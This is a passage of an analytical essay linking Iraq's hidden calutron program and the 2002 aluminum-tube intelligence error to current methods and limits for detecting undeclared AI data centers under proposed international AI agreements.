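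The samples could also be misleading. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that a scientist from an American national laboratory apparently carried nuclear particles from home to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors collected them. The concrete in one building contained almost as much uranium as a minable ore. The laboratories also showed that steel pieces some people had taken for centrifuge parts were not maraging steel, the kind needed for centrifuge rotors.

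It is less clear how much the dust contributed to Iraq's admission. The Office of Technology Assessment writes that the evidence was compelling after three inspections and forced Iraq to reveal the program. But Iraq declared the program just as the third inspection was starting. The second team had left only four days earlier, so the results available by then must have come mostly or entirely from the first team's 79 samples. The 0.06% measurement came later, from a collector the third team recovered. Donohue and Zeisler, writing within a year of these events, describe the laboratory work mainly as confirmation of what inspectors had found. The convoy probably did more than the samples to make Iraq admit the program, though the samples made it harder for Iraq to lie about the details.

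### Which clues required the right idea

The electrical supply and the layout of the halls at Tarmiya were useful as evidence only to people who knew what a calutron plant looked like, such as the veterans of Oak Ridge. Anyone could see from the discs that Iraq was hiding something large and heavy, but guessing that the discs were magnet poles required some knowledge of calutrons or the defector's story.

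Other clues were useful even to people who had the wrong idea about the program, or none. Analysts who thought Tarmiya made missiles could see from the rush to empty it that it was important. The refusals at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah were suspicious whatever the trucks carried. The defector could explain the program correctly, though his listeners still had to believe him. A laboratory can detect altered uranium without any theory of how it was altered. Inferring calutrons from depleted uranium did require knowledge of enrichment methods, but after the measurement, experts had to consider a method they had dismissed.

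Most of the clues that could be recognized without already suspecting calutrons became available only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. Iraq evacuated Tarmiya after an air attack, and it moved the magnets and turned inspectors away because the cease-fire had given the UN the right to look for them. Before 1991 Iraq had no reason to carry its separators into the open. A defector could have come forward earlier, or swipe samples at Tuwaitha might have picked up the dust. Otherwise, someone would have had to think of calutrons first.

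## The opposite error over aluminum tubes in 2002

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Their main evidence was an order for aluminum tubes, which they believed were for gas centrifuges. The tubes were almost certainly for rockets, and the nuclear program had ended in 1991. The agencies had overlooked an Iraqi enrichment plant before then, and the memory of that mistake helped them believe Iraq was building another.

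### Ten years of suspicion

The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, investigated the error and reported in 2005. Its account starts after the Gulf War, when intelligence agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought. According to the commission, this "humbling discovery" strongly influenced the agencies' assessments throughout the early 1990s and afterwards.

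Missing Iraq's electromagnetic separation program before 1991 at first made US intelligence agencies suspicious but not credulous. In 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to restart its nuclear program in secret and would most likely choose centrifuges. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, and admitted that they could not tell whether it had begun. Even in December 2000, two years after UN inspectors had left, they saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps.

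In 2000 Iraq ordered 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy, 7075-T6, through a company in Jordan. Each was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. A Chinese factory was to make them. The head of an Australian firm that handled the order became worried and told his country's intelligence service. No seller of calutron parts to Iraq is known to have done anything similar, but these tubes were on a list of goods Iraq was not allowed to import. In mid-2001 Jordanian and American agents seized a shipment of about 3,000 tubes in Jordan.

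### The argument for centrifuges

Centrifuge rotors are strong tubes, so it was reasonable to worry about the order. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the alloy, dimensions, price and tight manufacturing tolerances went far beyond what a rocket needed. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, agreed that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings, which made the CIA more confident.

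The CIA knew that the tubes were not ideal for centrifuges. It argued that Iraq would build what it could, and that old designs with aluminum rotors were the only ones Iraq had managed without extensive foreign help. One of these designs, named after the American physicist Jesse Beams, had walls more than 3 mm thick. The CIA's argument was sensible after the discovery of the calutrons, which specialists had also dismissed as outdated.

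The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed. It thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick, and it expected Iraq to return to the more modern German design it had been copying before the war. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that such tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's prewar prototype could do four to five times as much enrichment work, so Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines built from the tubes to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The order was large enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, presumably with each tube cut in two, and no country with a secret program had ever run close to that many.

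The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, sided with the Energy Department. In its dissent, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reprints, INR also mentioned the very large number of tubes, the way the Iraqis had tested them and how little they had done to keep the purchase secret.

Energy's argument about inefficiency was not reliable by itself, because experts had rejected calutrons for much the same reason and Iraq had built them anyway. The better argument was that the tubes matched the casings of the Nasser 81, a ground-launched rocket that Iraq had told inspectors about in 1996. Iraq had copied it from an Italian aircraft rocket, the Medusa. The tubes and casings were made of the same alloy and had the same dimensions, including the wall thickness. Energy circulated these details in August 2001.

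| Feature | Argument for centrifuges | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 alloy | suggests nuclear use | 14 other countries, and Iraq itself, had used it in rockets |
| 3.3 mm walls | too thick for a rocket | identical to the Nasser 81 |
| Tight tolerances | excessive for a rocket | looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuge specifications |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | high, so the order was a priority | an American maker quoted $19.27 for less exact tubes |
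| Iraq's explanation | a cover story for centrifuges | Iraq had declared the rocket in 1996 |

The Army center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa rocket, but the agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

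A contractor tested whether the tubes were strong enough to serve as rotors. It first spun one at 60,000 revolutions a minute, a rim speed of about 250 meters a second for a tube of this width. Tests at higher speeds in January 2003 seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the equipment might have failed instead, and the contractor issued a correction that, in the CIA's view, showed the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute, or about 380 meters a second. The Department of Energy was not persuaded. The tests could not establish what Iraq wanted the tubes for, since even a clear result would have shown only that they could serve as rotors, which every agency already accepted.

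The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of all the agencies, nevertheless called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was restoring its enrichment program. Only INR rejected the broader conclusion. Energy still thought Iraq was rebuilding the program, based on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports of uranium purchases in Africa that turned out to rest on forged documents. The WMD Commission considered this position flawed. An Energy analyst admitted to the commission that the department had not wanted to deny the program's revival just before a war.

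As supporting evidence, the estimate also said that many of the staff at a planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge program, but they had actually worked on EMIS.

### What the tubes were for

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the order was "best explained" by the 81 mm rocket. It found no design for a centrifuge with an 81 mm rotor. The former head of the centrifuge program said he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing the size of the machine he knew, and that a new effort would more likely have used carbon fiber. Iraq already had 500 tons of 120 mm aluminum shafts, a better width for centrifuges, and was using them in work on the rockets.

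The tolerances were tight for ordinary engineering reasons. The rockets scattered badly, and in 2000 a committee of engineers tried to make them more uniform. Earlier drawings had allowed a casing's mass to vary by 100 or 150 grams either way, and the committee cut this to 30 grams. A production engineer then demanded walls twice as even as the rocket needed, to make sure the finished parts would pass military inspection. The tubes were carefully packed and given a protective coating because German tubes bought in the 1980s had corroded in outdoor storage, and the official in charge of military industry had been angry when he saw them.

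This account has weaknesses. In late 2002 Iraq successfully flew rockets with cruder, domestically made casings, so it probably never needed such exact tubes. The Iraqi witnesses also contradicted one another and had good reason to deny a nuclear purpose. But engineers often over-specify parts to protect themselves, and the tubes' physical match with an existing rocket doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

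### How much the surprise of 1991 explains

Several people involved in the estimate, or in reviewing it, have linked the error to the earlier miss. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such estimates, later said that by 2002 analysts had begun to worry about another "surprise similar to the one in 1991". RFE/RL reported that Laurence Silberman, one of the commission's chairmen, blamed old assumptions from the Gulf War. In CBS News' *U.S. invasion of Iraq 20 years later* (2023), Andy Makridis, who briefed the president for the CIA at the time, says the agency had underestimated Iraq before the first war and "you can't unknow that". When analysts found little evidence, he says, they supposed there must be more they weren't seeing.

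The CIA's own retrospective, *Misreading Intentions*, is dated 5 January 2006. The agency declassified it in 2012, with many deletions, at the request of a private research group, which describes it in *The CIA Iraq 'mea culpa'* (National Security Archive, 2012). The released passages emphasize Iraq's behavior after the Gulf War more than what analysts had missed before it.

According to the findings that Time magazine quotes, intrusive inspections alarmed Iraq's leaders, who secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence. That made it hard to prove later that the weapons were gone. When Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq feared what he would reveal and began to disclose more. The new disclosures were a clumsy but genuine move toward openness, but analysts took them as confirmation of how much Iraq could hide. The retrospective concludes that once a party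 has proved "an effective deceiver", that knowledge strongly influences anyone judging it.

The National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the CIA's acknowledgment that most of what Iraq was saying by late 1995 was accurate, and that analysts had not spent enough time considering that possibility. Iraq continued to deceive inspectors, but analysts misread its reasons, which included protecting the regime's security and reputation. Saddam Hussein later told interrogators that he had wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

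These explanations are a little convenient, because it is less embarrassing for an agency to say that it learned a lesson too well than to admit that it had not looked up the size of a rocket. Energy and INR also knew about the surprise of 1991, and they assessed the tubes correctly. The memory of 1991 had not led anyone to announce a revived program in the 1990s.

Still, the earlier miss probably made analysts readier to accept weak evidence. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why the CIA treated Iraq's true account of the tubes as a sign of guilt. The WMD Commission found that this reasoning made the centrifuge theory almost impossible to disprove, because its supporters counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favor. Iraq's lies after 1991 made that reasoning look prudent. The failure to compare the tubes with the rocket was ordinary bad work, and analysts might have abandoned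 the theory if they had made the comparison.

### Other causes

The agencies had almost no sources inside Iraq who could tell them what its leaders intended, and they wrote the estimate in a hurry. The commission blames both problems, but it puts poor technical analysis first. A claim that Saddam was personally interested in the tubes rested on one report from a foreign service, and the estimate did not mention that two CIA officers who had been at the relevant meeting remembered the conversation differently.

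Michael Morell, a former senior CIA official who presents the CBS News program, adds that analysts based one uncertain judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. He also says they claimed high confidence in all their weapons judgments without thinking it through. The estimate claimed only moderate confidence in its nuclear judgment, though even that was too much. Another review, published by the CIA, criticizes the separation of technical analysis from political and cultural analysis. That separation may have mattered here, since the tight tolerances made more sense to someone who knew how much Iraqi engineers feared their superiors.

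The role of political pressure is more disputed. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any assessment of Iraq's weapons. The National Security Archive (2013) points to a British memo of July 2002, in which the head of British foreign intelligence reported from Washington that "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack faults the agencies for overestimating the programs and the administration for stretching the estimates to argue for immediate war. The CIA had formed its view of the tubes in 2001, before the public campaign for war, so pressure can't easily explain that view, but it may help explain why so few people wanted to reopen the question.

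### Fifty false alarms for one real program

Even careful analysts face a problem with numbers, because secret programs are rare and suspicious purchases are common. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 suspicious sites or purchases, only one of which belongs to a real program. Its test catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. On average it will flag

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 real cases

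999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 innocent ones

So there are about 50 false alarms for the one real program, and the chance that a flagged site is real is 0.9/50.9, or less than 2%. Someone who hears that a test catches 90% of real programs can easily assume that a flagged site is 90% likely to be one.

An agency that has been surprised by an unexpected technology will naturally add it to the list. If it runs a separate test for each technology, with the same error rate and with errors that are independent of one another, the false alarms grow as follows:

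| Technologies tested for | False alarms among 999 innocent cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 97 |
| 5 | 226 |

An agency that tests only for centrifuges has little chance of flagging a calutron plant except by accident. Adding a test for calutrons raises that chance to about 90%, but it also produces more false alarms. Some of these would overlap, since the same factory might look suspicious for several reasons, though the wider search would still add a considerable number.

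The result also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. If the chance of a real program was one in two before the test, instead of one in 1,000, the same flag raises it to about 95%. Analysts who remembered 1991 could similarly come to see a doubtful purchase as near proof. A fairly high starting estimate was reasonable given Iraq's history, but the tubes were much weaker evidence than the test in the example, which seldom flags innocent cases. Iraq would have ordered exactly these tubes if it were only making rockets, so the order should have changed the analysts' opinion very little.

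A second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would cut the 50 false alarms to two or three and still catch the real program about 80% of the time. Comparing the tubes with the Nasser 81 rocket could have served as that test, but once the CIA had decided that the rocket was a cover story, no result of the comparison could clear the tubes.

Inspectors can also check the flagged sites in person. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 Iraqi sites in the less than four months it had after returning in November 2002. At that pace, visiting 50 wrongly flagged sites would take about five weeks, and visiting 226 would take five months or more. A visit does not always settle the matter, as the first inspection of Tarmiya had shown, but this time the inspectors were right. They concluded that the tubes were probably for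 rockets, and on 7 March 2003, 13 days before the invasion began, the agency's director told the Security Council that there was no indication of resumed nuclear activities.

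## What searches for hidden AI data centers look for today

Researchers who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have proposed international agreements to limit its development. A government would be unlikely to limit its own development unless it could check that its rivals were doing the same. Most proposals would have it check the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Checking only declared chips would leave the same gap that nuclear safeguards left in Iraq. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists a separate task of verifying that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such undeclared facilities "dark compute".

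Hidden AI data centers leave five main kinds of trace. A data center needs cooling equipment and a large power supply, both often visible from above. Sales records show how many chips exist and who bought them. Builders usually need permits, and people who build or run a site can talk about it. No agreement that calls for such searches is in force, and intelligence agencies don't publish their results, so most evidence on how well these traces work comes from researchers using commercial satellite images and public records.

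The research group Epoch AI maps large AI data centers in this way, and its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation. Permit applications can also reveal a data center. The generators pollute the air when they run, so an operator in the United States normally needs an air quality permit for them, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name.

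### Detection limits by size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before each method of finding it stops working. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, less than the roughly 15 MW that Tarmiya was probably using in late 1990.

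Nearly all that electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. A 10 MW data center needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though its computers fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual. A 1 MW data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 100 kW one fits into a 12-meter shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioners.

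| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Known data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | somewhere in between |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts in the last column are worldwide estimates from 2023 and are probably too low. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

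The limit of 10 MW rests largely on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also limited evidence, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

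They do not report the classifier's false alarm rate, which matters as much here as it did with the aluminum tubes. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce thousands of false alarms there alone.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tests how well general-purpose satellite image models recognize infrastructure. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real data centers that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The best model scored 0.51 on data centers, against 0.29 for a baseline with random features. If that model's two kinds of error are about equally common, it finds about half the data centers, and about half its flags are wrong. No model scored above 0.20 on transmission substations. *Infra-Bench CLS* trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, so a system designed to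 recognize these sites would probably do better.

Other methods also have limits. Electricity records can reveal a data center because its load hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. A cryptocurrency mine would be as good a cover story for a hidden data center as heavy machine tools were for Tarmiya. Searchers also need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and the owner could avoid them by generating power on site. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so searchers can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

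### How much of the world's AI computing researchers can account for

AI chips are much easier to count than the iron blocks and copper coils of a calutron, because they are recognizable and very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

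*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Inspectors who tracked every new chip from the factory onward would have to search only for chips made before the agreement began.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 15%, and had traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since Epoch AI estimates that the most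 powerful known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s.

Epoch AI has located much more since then. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The older figure counts chips while the newer one counts computing capacity, and the large new sites tend to have the most powerful chips, so coverage hasn't necessarily tripled. The wide interval shows that nobody knows the world total very well.

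The remaining half or so of the capacity isn't deliberately hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it warns that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Most of the chips have well-known owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. However, it says in its *FAQ* that it has no definitive breakdown of the owners it groups as "Other".

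The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but some have certainly been smuggled there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. In trade statistics for 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a gap indicates that chips have probably gone missing, but it doesn't show which buildings they are in.

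### Huawei's buildings at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. The study is a good example of how researchers combine these traces, although Huawei was not hiding the site. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, Huawei's documents describe servers there designed for large AI models, and the local government announces progress on the buildings. The hard part was working out how much computing power the site contained.

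Huawei's Horinger data center campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite pictures and compared the roofs. Buildings in the North zone had few or no cooling towers. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average and therefore need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in each of the other zones.

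They then estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, using a model that Epoch AI had built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI had checked the method at a Google data center in Omaha, where seven towers with two fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's rule of thumb is 3 gallons a minute for each ton of cooling, and a ton is about 4.4 kW, so the permit implies

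144,480 / 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The model's estimate for the four buildings at Horinger was 286 MW. The operators had reportedly filled only about 76% of the server racks in the wider development zone, and applying that share lowers the estimate to about 217 MW.

The pictures also showed which buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored ghosts in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports these ghosts over one building in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third that August. What looked like water vapor was also visible above some of the first building's towers in March 2026. The fourth building showed no sign of operation, although a local government notice said it had passed a completion step in September. The three running buildings account for about 170 MW.

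No picture showed the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their types and numbers from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that each chip went into service four months after it was sold. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to nearly 80,000 H100s. The 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000, roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

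The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of computer power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and the guesses about full racks and chip types add to the error. As a check, Cottier and Bye point out that the site would have used a plausible 11% of the 910C chips sold. This check is weaker than it looks, because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

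Cooling equipment shows how much power a site can use, but how much computing that power supports depends on the chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, and Colossus 2 gets about 1,180. At those rates, a hidden site at the 10 MW detection limit could have about 4,800 H100-equivalents or about 11,800. That number will keep rising as chips become more efficient.

Horinger is 17 times larger than that limit, and its owner advertised it. The study shows that outsiders can estimate the size of a large foreign data center to within a factor of about two without the owner's help, but it is a weak test of whether they could find a secret one.

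### The thresholds in proposed agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. It would require monitoring of any collection of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and draw about 16 kW, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate only data centers with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the proposed threshold.

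Scher and colleagues don't expect satellites to fill this gap. They propose gathering AI chips into monitored facilities, having each state track down the chips in its own territory, and using intelligence and challenge inspections (visits to suspect sites) against cheating. This could work well against a company that ignores its government. But if the government itself is cheating, it is responsible for finding the chips it is hiding, and the other parties have only intelligence and inspections to rely on. Scher and colleagues concede that ruling out a secret project with undeclared chips is a significant challenge.

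Agreements can also ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans at 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues), 10²⁵ (Al Ramiah and colleagues) and 10²⁷ (Miotti and colleagues, and also Aguirre). How large a hidden site would have to be to break each ban follows from simple arithmetic. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps 40% of that. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in

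10²⁴ / (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A cheater would need about 80,000 H100s to break a ban at 10²⁷ operations within a year, and a site that large would be difficult to hide. But a 1 MW site with the same chillers as a supermarket could break a ban at 10²⁴ in a month. Satellite searches are therefore a reasonable way to police the looser proposals but nearly useless for the strictest one. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a cheater might split a large training run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, about half the smallest size that searchers can reliably find.

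### Searching for what known data centers look like

Before 1991, analysts looked for the kinds of nuclear plant they expected Iraq to build. People who search for data centers also start from examples. When researchers at Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to a known Amazon site in Indiana. This is a sensible way to find more Amazon data centers, but it would not help much with a building that looked like none of the known ones.

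A classifier has the same weakness, and testing it on known data centers won't reveal it. Clymer's program found all the sites above 10 MW that someone had already identified. A type of data center that nobody had recognized would be missing from the examples used to build and test the program, so the score would still be 100%. The examples also skew toward large sites. The 96 in Epoch AI's database have an average capacity of 157 MW.

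Epoch AI has found exceptions to its own list of features. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. In China, operators often put the substation inside a rectangular building, much as Iraq put Tarmiya's transformers behind doors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size. An underestimate that made an AI data center look like an ordinary one would have been easier to miss.

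Leaving out Horinger's North zone depends on the same kind of expectation. The exclusion is probably right, because its buildings are like the others at the site, and Huawei had fitted those with far more cooling. But the same rule would have excluded an Amazon hall full of AI chips.

Epoch AI expects halls without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. This is likely for companies that want cheap computing, but a government hiding a data center could spread the same chips over a larger area and accept the extra cost, as Iraq did with its calutrons. It might also use older chips or need less computing than searchers assume.

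Analysts usually advise against relying on appearance alone. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as one tool among several. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to six stronger and largely independent layers of verification. Three of these layers are technical and monitor the chips themselves, and the others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms and has a separate group for covert projects. Combining sources helped Epoch AI estimate the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Its six estimates, based on company reports, chips and cooling equipment, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and after comparing them it settled on 147 MW.

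This reply is sound as long as the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose that three methods each find 60% of hidden sites. If their errors are independent, all three miss a site only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so together they find about 94%. Now suppose that a quarter of hidden sites are of a type that none of the methods can recognize, and that each method finds 80% of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, but together they find only

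0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 74%

Adding more methods with the same blind spot could never raise this above 75%. The export control lists and the intelligence assessments of Iraq shared such a blind spot. Sources can also be less independent than they appear. For instance, the FAS study draws on Epoch AI's project, and its author had contributed to that project, so agreement between the two would prove little.

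Searches for cooling plants, generators and substations depend on an assumption about what a data center looks like. Chip records can show that 10,000 chips are missing regardless of what building they are in, though someone still has to decide which chips to count. Insiders can also reveal a site that doesn't match searchers' expectations, as the Iraqi defector did in 1991. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but consider the programs' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A site with a thousand chips needs only a small staff, so it has few potential informants, and it is also about the size at which satellite images stop being useful.

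## AI computing that such searches might not expect

In the 1980s any specialist in uranium enrichment could have explained how a calutron worked. Analysts left it out of their forecasts because it wasted electricity and labor, and they assumed a secret program would avoid such waste. The equivalent for AI would be a published training method that could produce a powerful model but that no company would choose because it costs more or takes longer.

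The literature on AI agreements describes at least four forms of AI computing that searchers might not expect: older AI chips, consumer graphics cards, training spread over several smaller sites, and data centers in unusual places such as the seabed.

### Older chips and a run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a secret project wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and its chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. Together they need a rated speed of

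10²⁶ / (100 × 86,400 s × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the project needs about 29,000 of them. At 1.3 kW each, including each chip's share of the rest of the server, they draw 38 MW. That is more than twice what Tarmiya was probably using in late 1990, and well above the 10 MW or so at which satellite searches start to work.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the older A100 at 312 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 990 trillion. The same run would take about 93,000 A100s. At roughly 0.8 kW each, they would draw 75 MW, and probably more in practice, because chips in a larger group spend more time waiting for one another. Neither power figure includes cooling.

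| Chips | Number | Power now | Power after a sixfold gain in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest chips, at Colossus 2's efficiency | varies | 25 MW | 4 MW |
| H100 | 29,000 | 38 MW | 6 MW |
| Huawei 910C, at Horinger's efficiency | 38,000 | 60 MW | 10 MW |
| A100 | 93,000 | 75 MW | 13 MW |

The last column allows for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the H100 site would shrink below 10 MW after nine months and the A100 site after a little over thirteen. The older chips' inefficiency makes the A100 site easier to find, but gives searchers only four or five extra months.

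The sixfold annual rate may be too high. Scher and Thiergart use an older estimate of about threefold a year, which would lengthen the nine months to about fifteen. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also notes that many improvements help large runs more than small ones, so a gain measured at the frontier may be smaller for someone with a sixth of the computing power. Davidson thinks the effect is minor, given how AI companies probably measure their progress. Either way, the site shrinks within a year or two, less time than Iraq spent building Tarmiya.

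Using older chips sacrifices much less energy efficiency than using calutrons did. A100s need twice as much electricity as H100s for the same computation, while calutrons needed thousands of times as much as centrifuges for the same enrichment.

Older chips would also be harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that inspectors could control chips they know about, but their confidence depends partly on excluding older chips that lack built-in security features. They suggest that externally attached devices might verify those chips, but call it an open question whether this would work in every case. Chips made before an agreement have also had time to change owners, so Scher and Thiergart want governments to start tracking resales well before any agreement exists.

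There are enough untraced chips to worry about. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper limit was about a million, and 29,000 is 3% of that. Most of the million are presumably in ordinary company server rooms, but nobody can show that all of them are.

### Consumer graphics cards

AI chips descend from graphics cards, which companies originally developed for video games. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards and ordinary processors out of scope, and say further research would have to establish whether this hardware could be used to break an agreement. They expect the question to become more important, naming training on consumer hardware as one of the trends that will make a given limit harder to enforce.

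Leaving the cards out is reasonable, since a paper has to limit its scope. But the nuclear trigger list also had to be limited, and it left out calutrons. The danger is that people designing a search program will copy the research's scope and forget that it was a choice.

Scher and Thiergart write that pooling consumer cards would cause major problems for verification if people could do it effectively for a large training run, and that preventing it could intrude on ordinary owners' privacy. Cryptocurrency miners have already pooled computers on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart add that whistleblowers or state intelligence would probably expose an attempt to gather large numbers of consumer cards.

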